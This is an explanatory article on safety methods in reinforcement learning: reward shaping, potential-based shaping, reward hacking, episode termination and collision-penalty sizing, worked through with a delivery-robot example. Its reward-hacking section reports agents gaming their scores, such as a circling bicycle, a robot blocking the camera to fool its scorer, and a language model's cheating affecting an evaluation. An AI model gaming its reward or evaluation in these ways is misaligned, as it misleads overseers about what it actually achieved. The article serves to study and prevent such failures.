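# Reward shaping, curated data and hand-written rules as safety methods in reinforcement learning, and their limits

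## How a controller learns, and what it means to call it safe

Reinforcement learning produces control programs by trial and error. Engineers define a score, let a program act, and have an algorithm adjust the program so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. They do not write down what a robot, car or chemical plant should do in each situation. The result is a learned controller, a program trained to choose actions for a physical or simulated system. Researchers have tried the method on many tasks, including driving, satellite docking, energy management and chemical processes. Gu, Yang and colleagues noted in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that most of this work was still done in simulation and did not account for safety.

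Safety needs separate attention because training optimizes only the score. Standard algorithms don't guarantee that the controller will respect safety limits, either during training or in use. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) calls this a major obstacle to using reinforcement learning where failures are dangerous. Engineers have long responded by adjusting the reward, selecting the training data, or adding explicit rules that block dangerous actions. What these methods can achieve depends on how the controller learns and how "safe" is defined.

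### States, actions and rewards

At each step, a parcel-delivery robot is in some state, which includes its position, its speed and its surroundings. It then takes an action, such as moving forward, turning or waiting. The policy maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. In current systems it is usually a neural network whose numerical parameters are adjusted during training. After each action, the robot is in a new state and the training algorithm receives a reward, which is a single number.

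The standard mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process, written (S, A, T, r, γ). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r is the reward function. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything that affects what happens next, such as a vehicle's speed as well as its position. In practice the condition often fails because a robot cannot observe everything relevant, such as a cyclist behind a parked van.

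The algorithm needs only samples of what happened after each action, so nobody has to know T in advance. This is much of the method's appeal, but it is also the source of the safety problem, because without T nobody can work out beforehand what an untried action will do.

The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one run of the task), with later rewards possibly discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

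With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 10 that lies three steps ahead counts as 7.29. A penalty for a crash 100 steps ahead keeps about 37% of its weight when γ is 0.99, but less than 0.003% when γ is 0.9. A controller trained with the lower value therefore has almost no incentive to avoid the crash until it is close.

Training raises the expected return, which averages over all possible outcomes and so can hide a rare disaster. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces a small example by Matthias Heger from 1994. One policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and a worst case of 44 + 2γ. Another yields 310 + 2γ every time. An algorithm that maximises expected return picks the first policy because its average is one point higher, even though its worst case is much lower.

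The delivery robot faces a similar choice. It earns 100 for arriving and loses 1 for every step. The short route takes 10 steps and has a 1% chance overall of a collision, which ends the trip without the 100. The long route takes 20 steps and has no risk. The robot can also stay parked, which earns 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, γ is 1 and any collision happens on the last step, so the robot loses 10 for steps on the short route even if it collides.

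The example is artificial, but the same conflict occurs in experiments. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes a simulated delivery drone that flies among buildings while wind sometimes pushes it off course. Trained without safeguards, the drone's controller learned to take the shortest and narrowest path, which had a relatively high risk of hitting a building.

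### Why trial and error includes bad trials

At the start of training, the algorithm has no information about which actions are good, so it has to try them. A common method, ε-greedy, usually takes the action that currently looks best, but takes a random action with a small probability ε. With ε = 0.1, a controller that makes 500 decisions in an episode makes about 50 of them at random. Engineers call this exploration, and without it the algorithm might never discover better actions.

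Random exploration does not avoid danger. García and Fernández point out that if an algorithm learns only from its own experience, the system must enter a bad state before the algorithm can label that state as bad. In a high-risk setting, some knowledge therefore has to come from outside. For example, someone can tell a robot to avoid a staircase so that it does not have to learn this by falling.

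How much this matters depends on the consequences of a mistake. In a video game a wrong move does little harm, as *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) points out, and the game starts again. García and Fernández give the contrasting example of a robot helicopter, which cannot recover on its own after a crash, so the crash both does damage and ends the learning.

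A controller that has stopped exploring and always takes the action it rates highest can still take an unsafe one, because its ratings are estimates from limited experience.

### Where the experience comes from, and where engineers can step in

Learning by interaction, as described so far, is the riskiest of three sources of experience. Another is demonstrations, which are recorded examples of a human or another controller doing the task. García and Fernández describe how Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng used them for helicopter control. A teacher performs the task while a recorder stores the states and actions, and an algorithm uses the recordings to build a model of how the machine responds. Reinforcement learning then looks for a good policy inside that model, where any crashes are simulated, and only the resulting policy goes onto the real machine.

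The other source is a fixed log, such as a year of readings from a plant that an older controller ran. Unlike with demonstrations, nobody has judged the logged behaviour to be good. The log contains good and poor decisions, with the rewards that followed, and the algorithm has to tell them apart without trying any actions itself. Training on demonstrations or a log does no harm to the real system, but it leaves open what the controller will do in a state missing from the data, a question García and Fernández raise about demonstrations.

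Each of the engineers' three methods acts on a different part of this process. Changing the reward alters the number that the training algorithm receives after each action. Selecting the data alters which states and actions the algorithm learns from. Explicit rules act on the action itself, through an action filter, a component between the policy and the system that checks each choice and can block or change it. *Don't do it* (2022) describes a simple case, in which hand-written rules check each choice of an ε-greedy controller and override the unsafe ones. For the delivery robot, an engineer could increase the penalty for collisions, train only on recordings of the long route, or write a rule that closes the short one.

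Changing the reward or the training data affects behaviour only through what the policy learns, so the trained policy can still choose a dangerous action. An action filter can block that action when the policy chooses it, however the training went.

Researchers had discussed risk in reinforcement learning since at least the 1990s, but according to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), García and Fernández were the first to group the methods, in 2015. They defined safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise the expected return in problems where it matters to perform reasonably or stay within safety limits "during the learning and/or deployment processes". They then divided the methods into two branches. Methods in the first change the optimisation criterion, so that the controller maximises the worst-case return instead of the average,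 maximises the return minus a measure of risk, or maximises the return subject to a limit. Methods in the second keep the criterion and change how the controller explores, using either outside knowledge, such as demonstrations and a teacher's advice, or a risk measure that steers which actions it tries.

In García and Fernández's 2015 scheme, changes to the reward belong to the criterion branch and demonstrations to the exploration branch. The action filter most closely resembles the scheme's teacher, who steps in with a safe action when the learner is about to do something catastrophic. The branches overlap, since García and Fernández conceded that a new criterion also changes how the controller explores. The scheme sorts methods by which part of the learning changes, but someone who has to decide whether to let a robot into a hospital corridor wants to know how far the resulting safety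 claim can be trusted.

### Three strengths of safety claim

The word "safe" has competing definitions. Gu and colleagues list several, including that the controller never reaches a state that humans have labelled unsafe, and that it can always get back to any state it has visited, so its errors are reversible. A delivery robot that rolls down a ramp too steep to climb can meet the first definition, since it has hit nothing, but it fails the second because it can't get back up.

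Once engineers have settled on a limit, such as keeping the robot half a metre away from people, they can write it as a function c that is positive when the robot is too close and zero or negative otherwise. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim about such a limit: soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees and hard guarantees. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) gives the same three levels as formulas.

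With a soft constraint, training encourages the controller to keep c ≤ 0, typically by penalizing violations, but the controller can still take any action. According to Krasowski and colleagues, such methods can be unsafe during training, especially early on, and usually produce a safer policy without any formal guarantee. Their advantage is that they need no explicit model of the system. Brunke and colleagues also include constrained Markov decision processes in this category. These methods cap the average total of violations per episode, which guarantees little about any single episode.

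A probabilistic guarantee states that the limit holds with at least a given probability. It makes a large difference whether that probability refers to a step or to an episode. Brunke and colleagues write it for each moment, as P(c ≤ 0) ≥ p. Mestres and colleagues write it for the whole episode:

P(s₀, s₁, …, s_T all lie in the safe set) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the risk that the designers accept. The humanoid robot in their experiments makes 50 decisions a second in episodes of 10 seconds, which is 500 decisions. If each were safe with probability 99.9%, and the risks were independent, an episode would pass without a violation only about 61% of the time (0.999 to the power of 500). Without independence the figure could be as low as 50%. Conversely, a designer who accepts a 1% risk per episode, and wants to be sure of it without assuming independence, can allow only 0.002% per decision. The period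 has to be finite as well. An event with a fixed small chance at every step becomes practically certain if the robot runs for long enough.

A hard guarantee is a proof that no violation occurs as long as stated assumptions hold. Krasowski and colleagues reserve the term "provably safe" for methods that give such a proof for both training and operation. These methods allow only actions that a checking procedure has verified as safe. The procedure may reject a harmless action but must never approve a dangerous one. This requires a model that covers everything the real system might do, including measurement errors and disturbances. Without such a model, the approach can't be used.

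A "hard" safety guarantee holds only while its assumptions do. If a proof assumes that the robot can always brake within a metre, the proof is still valid on an icy pavement, but the robot may hit a pedestrian because the assumption is false there. The specification can also be narrower than it sounds. In driving, engineers often prove what Krasowski and colleagues call legal safety, which does not count a collision as a violation if another road user made it unavoidable.

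The three strengths are not a ranking from bad to good. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) treats soft and hard limits as ends of a continuum, with the choice depending on the consequences of a violation. Hard limits suit cases where a single violation would be catastrophic, such as a collision or a voltage failure in a power grid, but they require an accurate model and make the controller somewhat overcautious. Soft limits suit exploration in simulation, preferences that are not physical limits, and lapses from which the system can recover, such as slightly excessive speed. One robot may have both kinds. Brunke and colleagues give the example of hard limits on the motor commands and soft limits on the state.

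### Safe while learning, safe in use

A safety claim of any strength also needs a defined period to which it applies. Brunke and colleagues distinguish the safety of the finished policy, which matters for certifying a machine that works near people, from safety during learning, which protects the hardware. A controller can have one without the other. For example, a controller that crashed ten thousand simulated robots while learning may still operate safely in a real corridor.

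For this reason many engineers train in simulation, where a violation wastes only computing time. Mestres and colleagues did so, then moved the policies to a real humanoid and a small drone with no further training. On a simulated walking task, the share of training episodes with at least one violation was substantially lower with their method than with a standard algorithm. They also prove that if the starting policy is safe, then with high probability no later version produced in training exceeds the limit by more than a small margin. The allowed chance of failure adds up with each update of the policy, so 1 in 100,000 per update leaves 98% confidence after 2,000 updates.

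According to the paper, its experiments do not meet some of the theorem's assumptions, including those about the number of sample episodes per update and the size of the updates, so the theorem cannot be taken as the explanation of the result. The evidence for the two robots is therefore the measured violation rate in simulation and the successful runs on hardware, which is respectable evidence but not a guarantee.

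When a controller has to learn on the real machine, safety during training is harder to achieve than safety afterwards. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) still describes safe exploration as "a fundamental challenge". Its algorithm keeps a finite set of plausible models of the system and accepts only behaviour that respects the limits under every one of them. Under certain regularity conditions, this guarantees safety with high probability throughout learning, and the paper reports tests in simulation and on robotic hardware. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) starts without a model and acknowledges that safety during training then depends on what the learner already knows about its environment. Its bound on the expected cost of violations is only as good as the learned estimate of risk, and such estimates tend to be poorest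 at the beginning.

Good behaviour in training may also fail to carry over when the situations in use are different, as when a robot that learned on dry paving meets wet leaves. Engineers call this difference distribution shift. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) adds that in a complex environment a controller is unlikely to meet some states often enough during training, and that sending it through all of them can be infeasible. It concludes that engineers have to verify the finished policy against the safety limits separately.

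## Reward shaping, and how agents exploit it

The delivery robot gets a reward of 100 for arriving and −1 for every step, and it moves at random at the start of training. If it can go in four directions and the shortest route is one particular sequence of 10 steps, its chance of following that route in its first 10 moves is 1 in 4¹⁰, or about one in a million. It will sometimes reach the door by a longer route. Until it does reach the door, every step scores −1 whichever way it goes, so the algorithm can't learn which moves are better. Engineers call a reward like this sparse, because the informative part comes rarely, and delayed, because it comes long after the decisions that led to it.

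Sparse and delayed rewards make training slow. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi et al., 2020) gives the example of OpenAI Five, a game-playing program that went through 180 years of game experience for each day of training. A physical robot cannot collect experience nearly that fast. Engineers therefore add rewards for partial progress. This practice, called reward shaping, draws on ideas from behavioural psychology. Shaping steers exploration towards the states that matter for the task, and *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) gives a formal account of the resulting speed-up.

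Reward shaping also looks useful for safety, since an engineer can reward a robot for keeping away from people as well as for getting closer to a door. But the added reward can change how much the robot gains from behaviours the engineer never considered.

### A bonus that pays for going in circles

In the best-known case, described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to keep a simulated bicycle upright and steer it to a goal 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle "drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters around the starting point", as quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It collected the bonus on the half of each circle where it was heading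 towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half, so circling earned more reward than reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm later solved the task.

The same arithmetic applies to the delivery robot. Suppose that each step covers one metre, the door is 10 metres away, and an engineer adds a bonus of 3 for every metre the robot gets closer, with no penalty for moving away. Ignoring collisions, delivering by the short route now earns 100 − 10 + 30 = 120. The robot can also step forward, which earns 3 − 1 = 2, and then step back, which earns −1. This two-step loop earns 1 net and returns the robot to where it started, so it can repeat the loop indefinitely. In 1,000 steps the loop earns 500 without delivering the parcel.

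The step cost does not prevent this looping, since the bonus is more than twice as large. With a bonus of 1 per metre, each loop would lose 1 and the robot would have no reason to repeat it. Discounting can also hide the problem. With γ = 0.99, looping forever is worth about 51 and delivering about 110, so the best policy still delivers. With γ = 0.999, looping is worth about 501 and delivering about 119, so the best policy loops. An engineer who tested the reward at γ = 0.99 would see the robot deliver, and could then cause the looping by raising γ, which seems unrelated to the bonus.

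### Shaping that cannot change the best policy

The fault in the bonus is that the robot gains 3 for moving closer but pays nothing back for moving away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to repair it in general. The engineer assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s, called its potential, and pays only for differences in potential. The shaping reward for going from state s to state s′ is

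F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the robot, a natural choice is Φ = −3 × the distance to the door in metres. The potential is −30 at the start and 0 at the door. With γ = 1, a step closer adds 3 to the reward and a step away subtracts 3. The loop's total reward is now 3 − 3 − 2 = −2, so the robot no longer gains by repeating it.

Ng and colleagues proved that with such a shaping reward, every policy that is optimal in the shaped problem is also optimal in the original one, and vice versa. The core of the argument is a sum in which almost everything cancels. Over an episode that visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

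[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens with γ²Φ(s₂) and with every later state except the last. What remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential of the end state is 0, the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀), whatever happens in between. For the robot it is 30. Shaping therefore changes the expected return of every policy that starts from the same state by the same constant, as Klassen notes, so it preserves their ranking, even among imperfect policies. This matters in practice because training seldom finds the exact optimum.

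With discounting, potential-based shaping can look wrong when it is working correctly. If γ is 0.99, a robot that stays parked at the start, where the potential is −30, receives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−30) + 30 = 0.3 on every step, apparently for doing nothing. If it waits forever, the discounted sum of these rewards is 0.3 / 0.01 = 30, the same total that every other policy gets from shaping.

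The theorem also has a converse. According to Ng and colleagues, any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the engineer knows something more about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens this result by showing that potential-based shaping remains the only safe addition even with certain kinds of knowledge about how the environment responds to actions. For any bonus that is not potential-based, there is some environment where it backfires, so the engineer has to check that it is safe in the robot's own environment. The bonus of 1 per metre, for example, is not potential-based, but it is harmless for the robot as long as each step has a penalty of 1.

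### What potential-based shaping does to learning

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so its benefit is faster learning. The ideal potential is the value of each state, which is the return the best policy would earn from there. For the robot, ignoring collisions, that value is 90 at the start, 91 one metre closer, and 99 one metre from the door. With γ = 1, a step along the short route earns −1 + 1 = 0 and a step backwards earns −1 − 1 = −2, so the algorithm can detect a mistake immediately instead of waiting for the end of the trip. Engineers have to estimate these values, because finding them exactly amounts to solving the task.

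Klassen's slides describe how Ng and colleagues chose potentials for two grid tasks. In one, an agent crosses a grid from corner to corner with a penalty of 1 per step, and each move goes the intended way only 80% of the time. They estimated the value of a state as minus the number of grid steps to the goal, divided by 0.8. In the other, the agent has to collect four numbered flags in order before it goes to the goal, and the potential depends on the number of flags collected. If the whole task takes about 40 steps, the potential rises by 8 with each flag. An engineer can use the same method for any job with identifiable stages, such as one where a robot has to fetch a parcel, take a lift and find a door.

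*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) offers another explanation of why this works. Many algorithms store Q-values, which estimate the return from taking an action in a state and acting well afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves the old estimate part of the way towards the reward plus the best estimate for the next state. Wiewiora compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to each of its Q-values. He proved that, given the same experience, the two change their Q-values by the same amounts throughout learning.

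One step by the robot shows this. The first learner starts with every Q-value at 0. It steps closer to the door and receives the step cost of −1 plus a shaping reward of 3, so its error is 2 + 0 − 0 = 2. The second learner starts with Q-values of −30 in the first state and −27 in the next, and receives only the step cost. Its error is −1 + (−27) − (−30) = 2. The two learners hold different Q-values, but the difference is the same for every action in a given state. Almost all methods of choosing actions, including ε-greedy, depend only on the differences between the actions' Q-values, so the two learners act alike.

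A shaping potential is therefore an initial guess about how good each state is, which training gradually corrects. A good guess speeds up training, and some engineers use one to make up for the slowdown that safety rules can cause. Training can become much slower if the guess is bad. Wiewiora points out that when the initial estimates are too low, the time needed to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. When they are too high and the environment has no randomness, that time grows much more slowly. The theorem guarantees that shaping does not change the best policy, but not that training will reach that policy in a reasonable time.

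Researchers can also break the theorem's conditions without noticing. People find it easier to tell a robot to "go right or down" than to supply a number for every state. Some researchers had proposed learning a potential from such advice during training, and claimed that this would leave the best policy unchanged if the potential started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues showed, in theory and in experiments, that the claim was false and that the advice could lead the agent to a worse policy. When they corrected the method, good advice no longer sped up learning. Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged and instead biases the agent's choice of actions towards the advice at the start of training, then reduces the bias to zero over time.

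### Why this protection is no help with safety

Potential-based shaping is trustworthy because it doesn't change which policy is best, but this also limits its use for safety. With its 1% collision risk included again, the short route has an expected return of 0.99 × 100 − 10 = 89, and the long route earns 80. Potential-based shaping adds 30 to both, giving 119 and 110, so the short route is still better by 9. No choice of potential can change this gap, because the potential adds only a constant that depends on the starting state.

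The result holds only if the potential is 0 at every end state, including a collision. Suppose the robot hits something halfway, 5 metres from the door, and the episode ends. Its potential rises from −15 to 0, so it receives a reward of 15 on impact. An engineer who saw this in a log would probably treat it as a bug and set the potential of the collision state to −15 to match the distance. A run that ends in that collision would then collect 15 from shaping in total, compared with 30 for a successful run. The engineer would have accidentally added a collision penalty, which is 15 here and would be smaller for crashes nearer the door.

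Potential-based shaping can still make training less dangerous. For example, a program learning to balance a pole on a moving cart might receive a penalty only when the pole falls. At first, every position short of a fall scores the same, and the program has to drop the pole many times before its estimates distinguish a slight lean from a steep one. A potential that decreases as the pole tilts provides that information from the first episode, so the program may need fewer falls to reach the same final policy.

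If the best policy for the original reward is unsafe, however, the engineer needs a reward that makes a safe policy best. The engineer might add a reward of 15 for choosing the long route, or penalize collisions. By making either change, the engineer deliberately gives up the theorem's protection. The engineer then has to check, as the bicycle's designers had to, whether the agent can collect any added reward in an unintended way.

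### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a learner scores well on the reward that the engineers wrote, called the proxy, but does badly by the standard they had in mind, called the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a program in a boat-racing game that, like the bicycle, went in circles, collecting bonus items and ignoring the track. It also describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but placed itself between the camera and the object, which misled the system scoring its attempts.

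Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that π′ has the higher expected return under the proxy and π has the higher expected return under the true reward. Training that moves from π to π′ then improves the proxy score but makes the behaviour worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each of which is really worth 1. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, the robot can never raise its proxy score by doing something worse overall. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although cleaning those two is worth twice as much. Ignoring small differences in value carries a similar risk. When the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1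 is safe. When the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy scores the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

The example has only eight possible policies, one for each set of rooms. For any finite list of policies, there is at least one unhackable pair of rewards that rank the policies differently, with neither reward constant. Skalse and colleagues proved that this is no longer true once the controller may choose actions with any probabilities. A proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. This is because the expected return is a weighted sum of how often the controller takes each action in each state, with the rewards as the weights. If two sets of weights differ in more than scale and potential-based terms, some small change in behaviour will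 raise one sum and lower the other.

Potential-based shaping is unhackable by this definition because it preserves the ranking of policies. The engineer's bonus of 1 per metre is hackable, even though the best policy under it is still to deliver, because it puts at least two of the worse policies in the wrong order. Whether that matters depends on where training stops. Skalse and colleagues defend the strict definition because nobody can predict which policies an algorithm will pass through or settle on. They concede that it is conservative and suggest future research on when a hackable proxy is safe enough under limited optimization.

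*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that the definition is too restrictive to be useful, and that it also counts cases nobody would call hacking. For example, training on the exact opposite of the true reward would make things worse, but that reward was never a sensible proxy. The paper proposes an alternative, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states formally. It uses a reference policy that the engineers already have, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. Hacking has occurred if the policy that is best for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference does. For the delivery robot, the reference might be a simple hand-written controller that always takes the long route and earns 80. The looping robot loses 1,000 in true reward over 1,000 steps, so it would count as hacking. A trained robot that delivered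 in 15 steps for a return of 85 would pass, though it is not optimal. This test is easier to apply to a real machine, but if the reference controller is itself unsafe, an unsafe policy could pass.

Experiments suggest that reward hacking is common and can appear abruptly. In 2022 Alexander Pan and colleagues wrote proxy rewards by hand for several simulated environments and trained controllers to maximize them. According to Skalse and colleagues, this led to reward hacking in 5 of the 9 settings. They describe the study as the first peer-reviewed work devoted to the problem. In some cases the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

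Early in training, a delivery robot that heads for the door more often collects more bonuses and makes more deliveries. Once the algorithm finds the loop, the score can go from 120 to 500 while deliveries stop. An engineer who watches only the training score sees steady progress. More training or a better algorithm makes this discovery more likely, so a reward that worked for a weak learner may fail with a stronger one. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot for which better optimization produced a cartwheeling motion that scored far above earlier results and broke the simulator.

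These findings date from 2022 or earlier, but the problem persists. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measured how long a task the language model GPT-5.6 Sol can complete, and found in June 2026 that the result depended on how the evaluators scored the model's cheating.

An incomplete reward can do as much damage as a badly chosen bonus. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in 2020 work discussed by Skalse and colleagues, studied a proxy reward that covers only some of the features people care about. They showed that optimizing such a proxy can drive the true reward arbitrarily low under certain assumptions, including that each further gain in a feature is worth less than the one before. Safety features are easy to leave out because a robot's task is simpler to describe than everything it should avoid on the way. The danger is a practical one for road vehicles, since *Reward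 (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, by Knox, Allievi and colleagues, found near-universal flaws in published rewards.

### When stopping the reward makes a violation cheaper

One common safeguard is to end the episode as soon as the controller breaks a safety limit, so that it earns nothing more. This works if the controller would make a net gain by continuing. Suppose the delivery robot starts 150 steps from the door and loses 1 on every step, whether it moves or stands still. Delivering the parcel gives a total of 100 − 150 = −50. Driving into a wall on the first step ends the episode at −1, so the safeguard makes an immediate crash the best policy.

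A subtler version affects robots in current research. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to walk to a target under lunar gravity and hold its gripper in a given position. They used a method called Constraints as Terminations, which turns each constraint violation into a probability δ that the reward stops, while the simulation runs to the end of the episode. For soft limits such as walking speed, δ grows with the size of the violation, up to 0.25. Any violation of a hard limit, such as falling over, is meant to set δ to 1. In practice the algorithm multiplies the current step's reward and all later rewards by 1 − δ.

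The difficulty arises when the reward contains penalties. Engineers usually discourage wasteful or jerky movement by subtracting a term λψ from the task reward r⁺, where ψ might be the power drawn by the joints and λ sets its weight. The algorithm then counts

(1 − δ)(r⁺ − λψ) = (1 − δ)r⁺ − (1 − δ)λψ

so a violation shrinks the penalty along with the reward. A power penalty of 2 costs only 1.5 when δ is 0.25, and costs nothing when δ is 1. The timing is unfortunate, because joint power rises with torque and joint speed, and those are two of the quantities that the safety limits cover. The robot gets a discount on its energy use when it is straining past its limits.

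This makes violating the limit worthwhile only when the total reward is negative. If the task reward on a step is 3 and the penalty is 2, a violation with δ = 0.25 reduces the net reward from 1 to 0.75, a smaller loss than the penalty was meant to ensure. If the task reward is 1 and the penalty is 2, the same violation raises the net reward from −1 to −0.75, so the robot gains by breaking the limit. Rewards tend to be low early in training, before the robot can do the task, so the second case is most likely then.

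Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues avoid the problem by rewarding low power instead of penalising high power. The reward falls smoothly towards zero as power rises, and for the legs it is 0.5 at zero power and about 0.18 at 450 watts. Since no term is negative, multiplying by 1 − δ can only lower the return. They argue for this rule from the formula and do not report a training run with ordinary penalties, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown. But the algebra is simple enough that anyone who combines penalties with this kind of termination should expect the effect.

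The same reward includes a bonus for bringing the robot's body near the target, and its design reflects the lesson of the bicycle example. The bonus stops growing once the body is within 0.3 metres. Without that cap, the robot would gain by moving its body right on top of the target, where the arm has no room to reach it. The bonus also multiplies the reward for positioning the gripper, so the robot cannot make up for a badly placed gripper by standing in the right spot. The bonus is not a difference of potentials, so the theorem on potential-based shaping does not cover it. Each feature prevents a particular exploit that the designers thought of.

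In 5,000 simulated episodes on easy terrain, the trained robot broke none of the hard limits, but it exceeded its speed limit of 0.25 metres per second 11.58% of the time. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues attribute the speeding to the task. The farthest targets were 2.5 metres away and each episode lasted 10 seconds, so the robot could reach them without speeding only by walking at exactly the limit throughout. For those targets, the reward for arriving was greater than the reward lost by speeding.

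## Penalties for unsafe behaviour, and how large they should be

When engineers find that a controller gains by breaking a limit, as the lunar robot did by speeding, they usually lower the reward for breaking it. The simplest way is a penalty, a fixed negative reward that the controller receives whenever it does something unsafe. Penalties work with any training algorithm because they change only the reward it receives, but choosing their size is hard.

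### What a collision has to cost

Suppose the delivery robot now receives a penalty of P for a collision, in addition to losing its reward of 100. With its 1% risk of collision, the short route is then worth 89 − 0.01P, while the long route is still worth 80. The long route is therefore better only if the penalty is above 900, which is nine times the reward for a delivery. If an engineer set the penalty at 100 to match that reward, or at 500 to leave a margin, the trained robot would still take the short route.

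The threshold also depends on the risk of a collision, which engineers rarely know in advance. For a risk of q it is 10/q − 100, so if the risk on the short route is 0.1%, the threshold is 9,900. A safer corridor needs a larger penalty to keep the robot out because the penalty applies less often. With P = 1,000, a collision counts as much as 1,000 extra steps, so a 0.1% risk counts about as much as one step, and the short route saves ten. If a collision really is only as bad as 1,000 steps, the robot should take the short route. If the hospital wants the robot to avoid that corridor as long as any such risk remains, a penalty of 1,000 is too small.

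Using a very large penalty to solve this causes trouble early in training, when the robot still steers badly. Suppose the robot crashes on half of its trips along the short route and has not yet found the long one. Its expected return from driving is 40 − 0.5P, so once P exceeds 80, it does better by staying parked, which earns 0.

| Penalty P | Short route, 1% risk | Short route, 0.1% risk | Short route, beginner with 50% risk |
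|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 89.9 | 40 |
| 80 | 88.2 | 89.8 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 79 | 88.9 | −460 |
| 10,000 | −11 | 79.9 | −4,960 |

The long route earns 80 and parking earns 0, whatever the penalty. The engineer needs a penalty above 900 to keep the trained robot off the short route at 1% risk, but one below 80 to keep the beginner moving, so no fixed penalty does both. A parked robot also gathers no driving experience, so it may never become skilled enough for driving to be worthwhile.

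A penalty also has no effect until the robot has collided. At 1% risk, the robot has a 37% chance of completing 100 trips without a collision, and until it has one, its experience is the same whether P is 900 or 9 million. If P is only just above the threshold, the difference between the routes is hard to detect even after many collisions. With P = 1,000, the average return is 79 on the short route and 80 on the long one, while a collision lowers a trip's return by 1,100. The robot would need about 12,000 trips on the short route to reduce the random error in its average return to 1 point, the difference between the routes.

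### What published driving rewards accepted

In a 2021 audit of rewards for autonomous driving, Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications and studied 10 of them closely, mostly by writing to the researchers who had designed the rewards. Only one of the 10 papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode.

The audit classified 13 of the 19 publications as using reward shaping. Some of the rewards encouraged the car to stay near the centre of its lane, some encouraged overtaking, and one penalized changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably. Of the 10 publications that the audit studied closely, eight used reward shaping, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the actual goal or discussed whether it preserved the best policy.

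The audit then compared the total reward for a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with the total for a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the second outcome. Nine of the 10 rewards gave enough information for the comparison, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher total.

The delivery robot earns a progress bonus of 3 per metre. If it crashes halfway along the short route, it has collected 15 in bonuses and lost 5 for its steps, which puts it 10 ahead of a parked robot. If the collision penalty is below 10, crashing still scores higher than staying parked.

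The two rewards that passed this test faced a stricter one, based on indifference points. The method uses three outcomes: a gamble that fails, a safe default, and a gamble that succeeds. It finds the probability p of success at which the gamble is worth exactly as much as the default:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

On the short route, a successful trip earns the robot 90 and a crash on the last step earns −10 − P, where P is the crash penalty. Parking earns 0, so driving and parking are equally good when the probability of a successful trip is p = (10 + P)/(100 + P). If P is 900, which is just enough to persuade a skilled robot to take the long route, p is 0.91. With that penalty, a robot that crashed on 9% of its trips, or once every 111 metres, would still do at least as well driving the short route as parking.

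An engineer can also choose an acceptable collision rate first and calculate the penalty from it. If the robot should stay parked whenever it would crash on more than one trip in 10,000, the penalty has to be 90/0.0001 − 100 = 899,900. This is better than guessing a penalty, because people can discuss what collision rate is acceptable.

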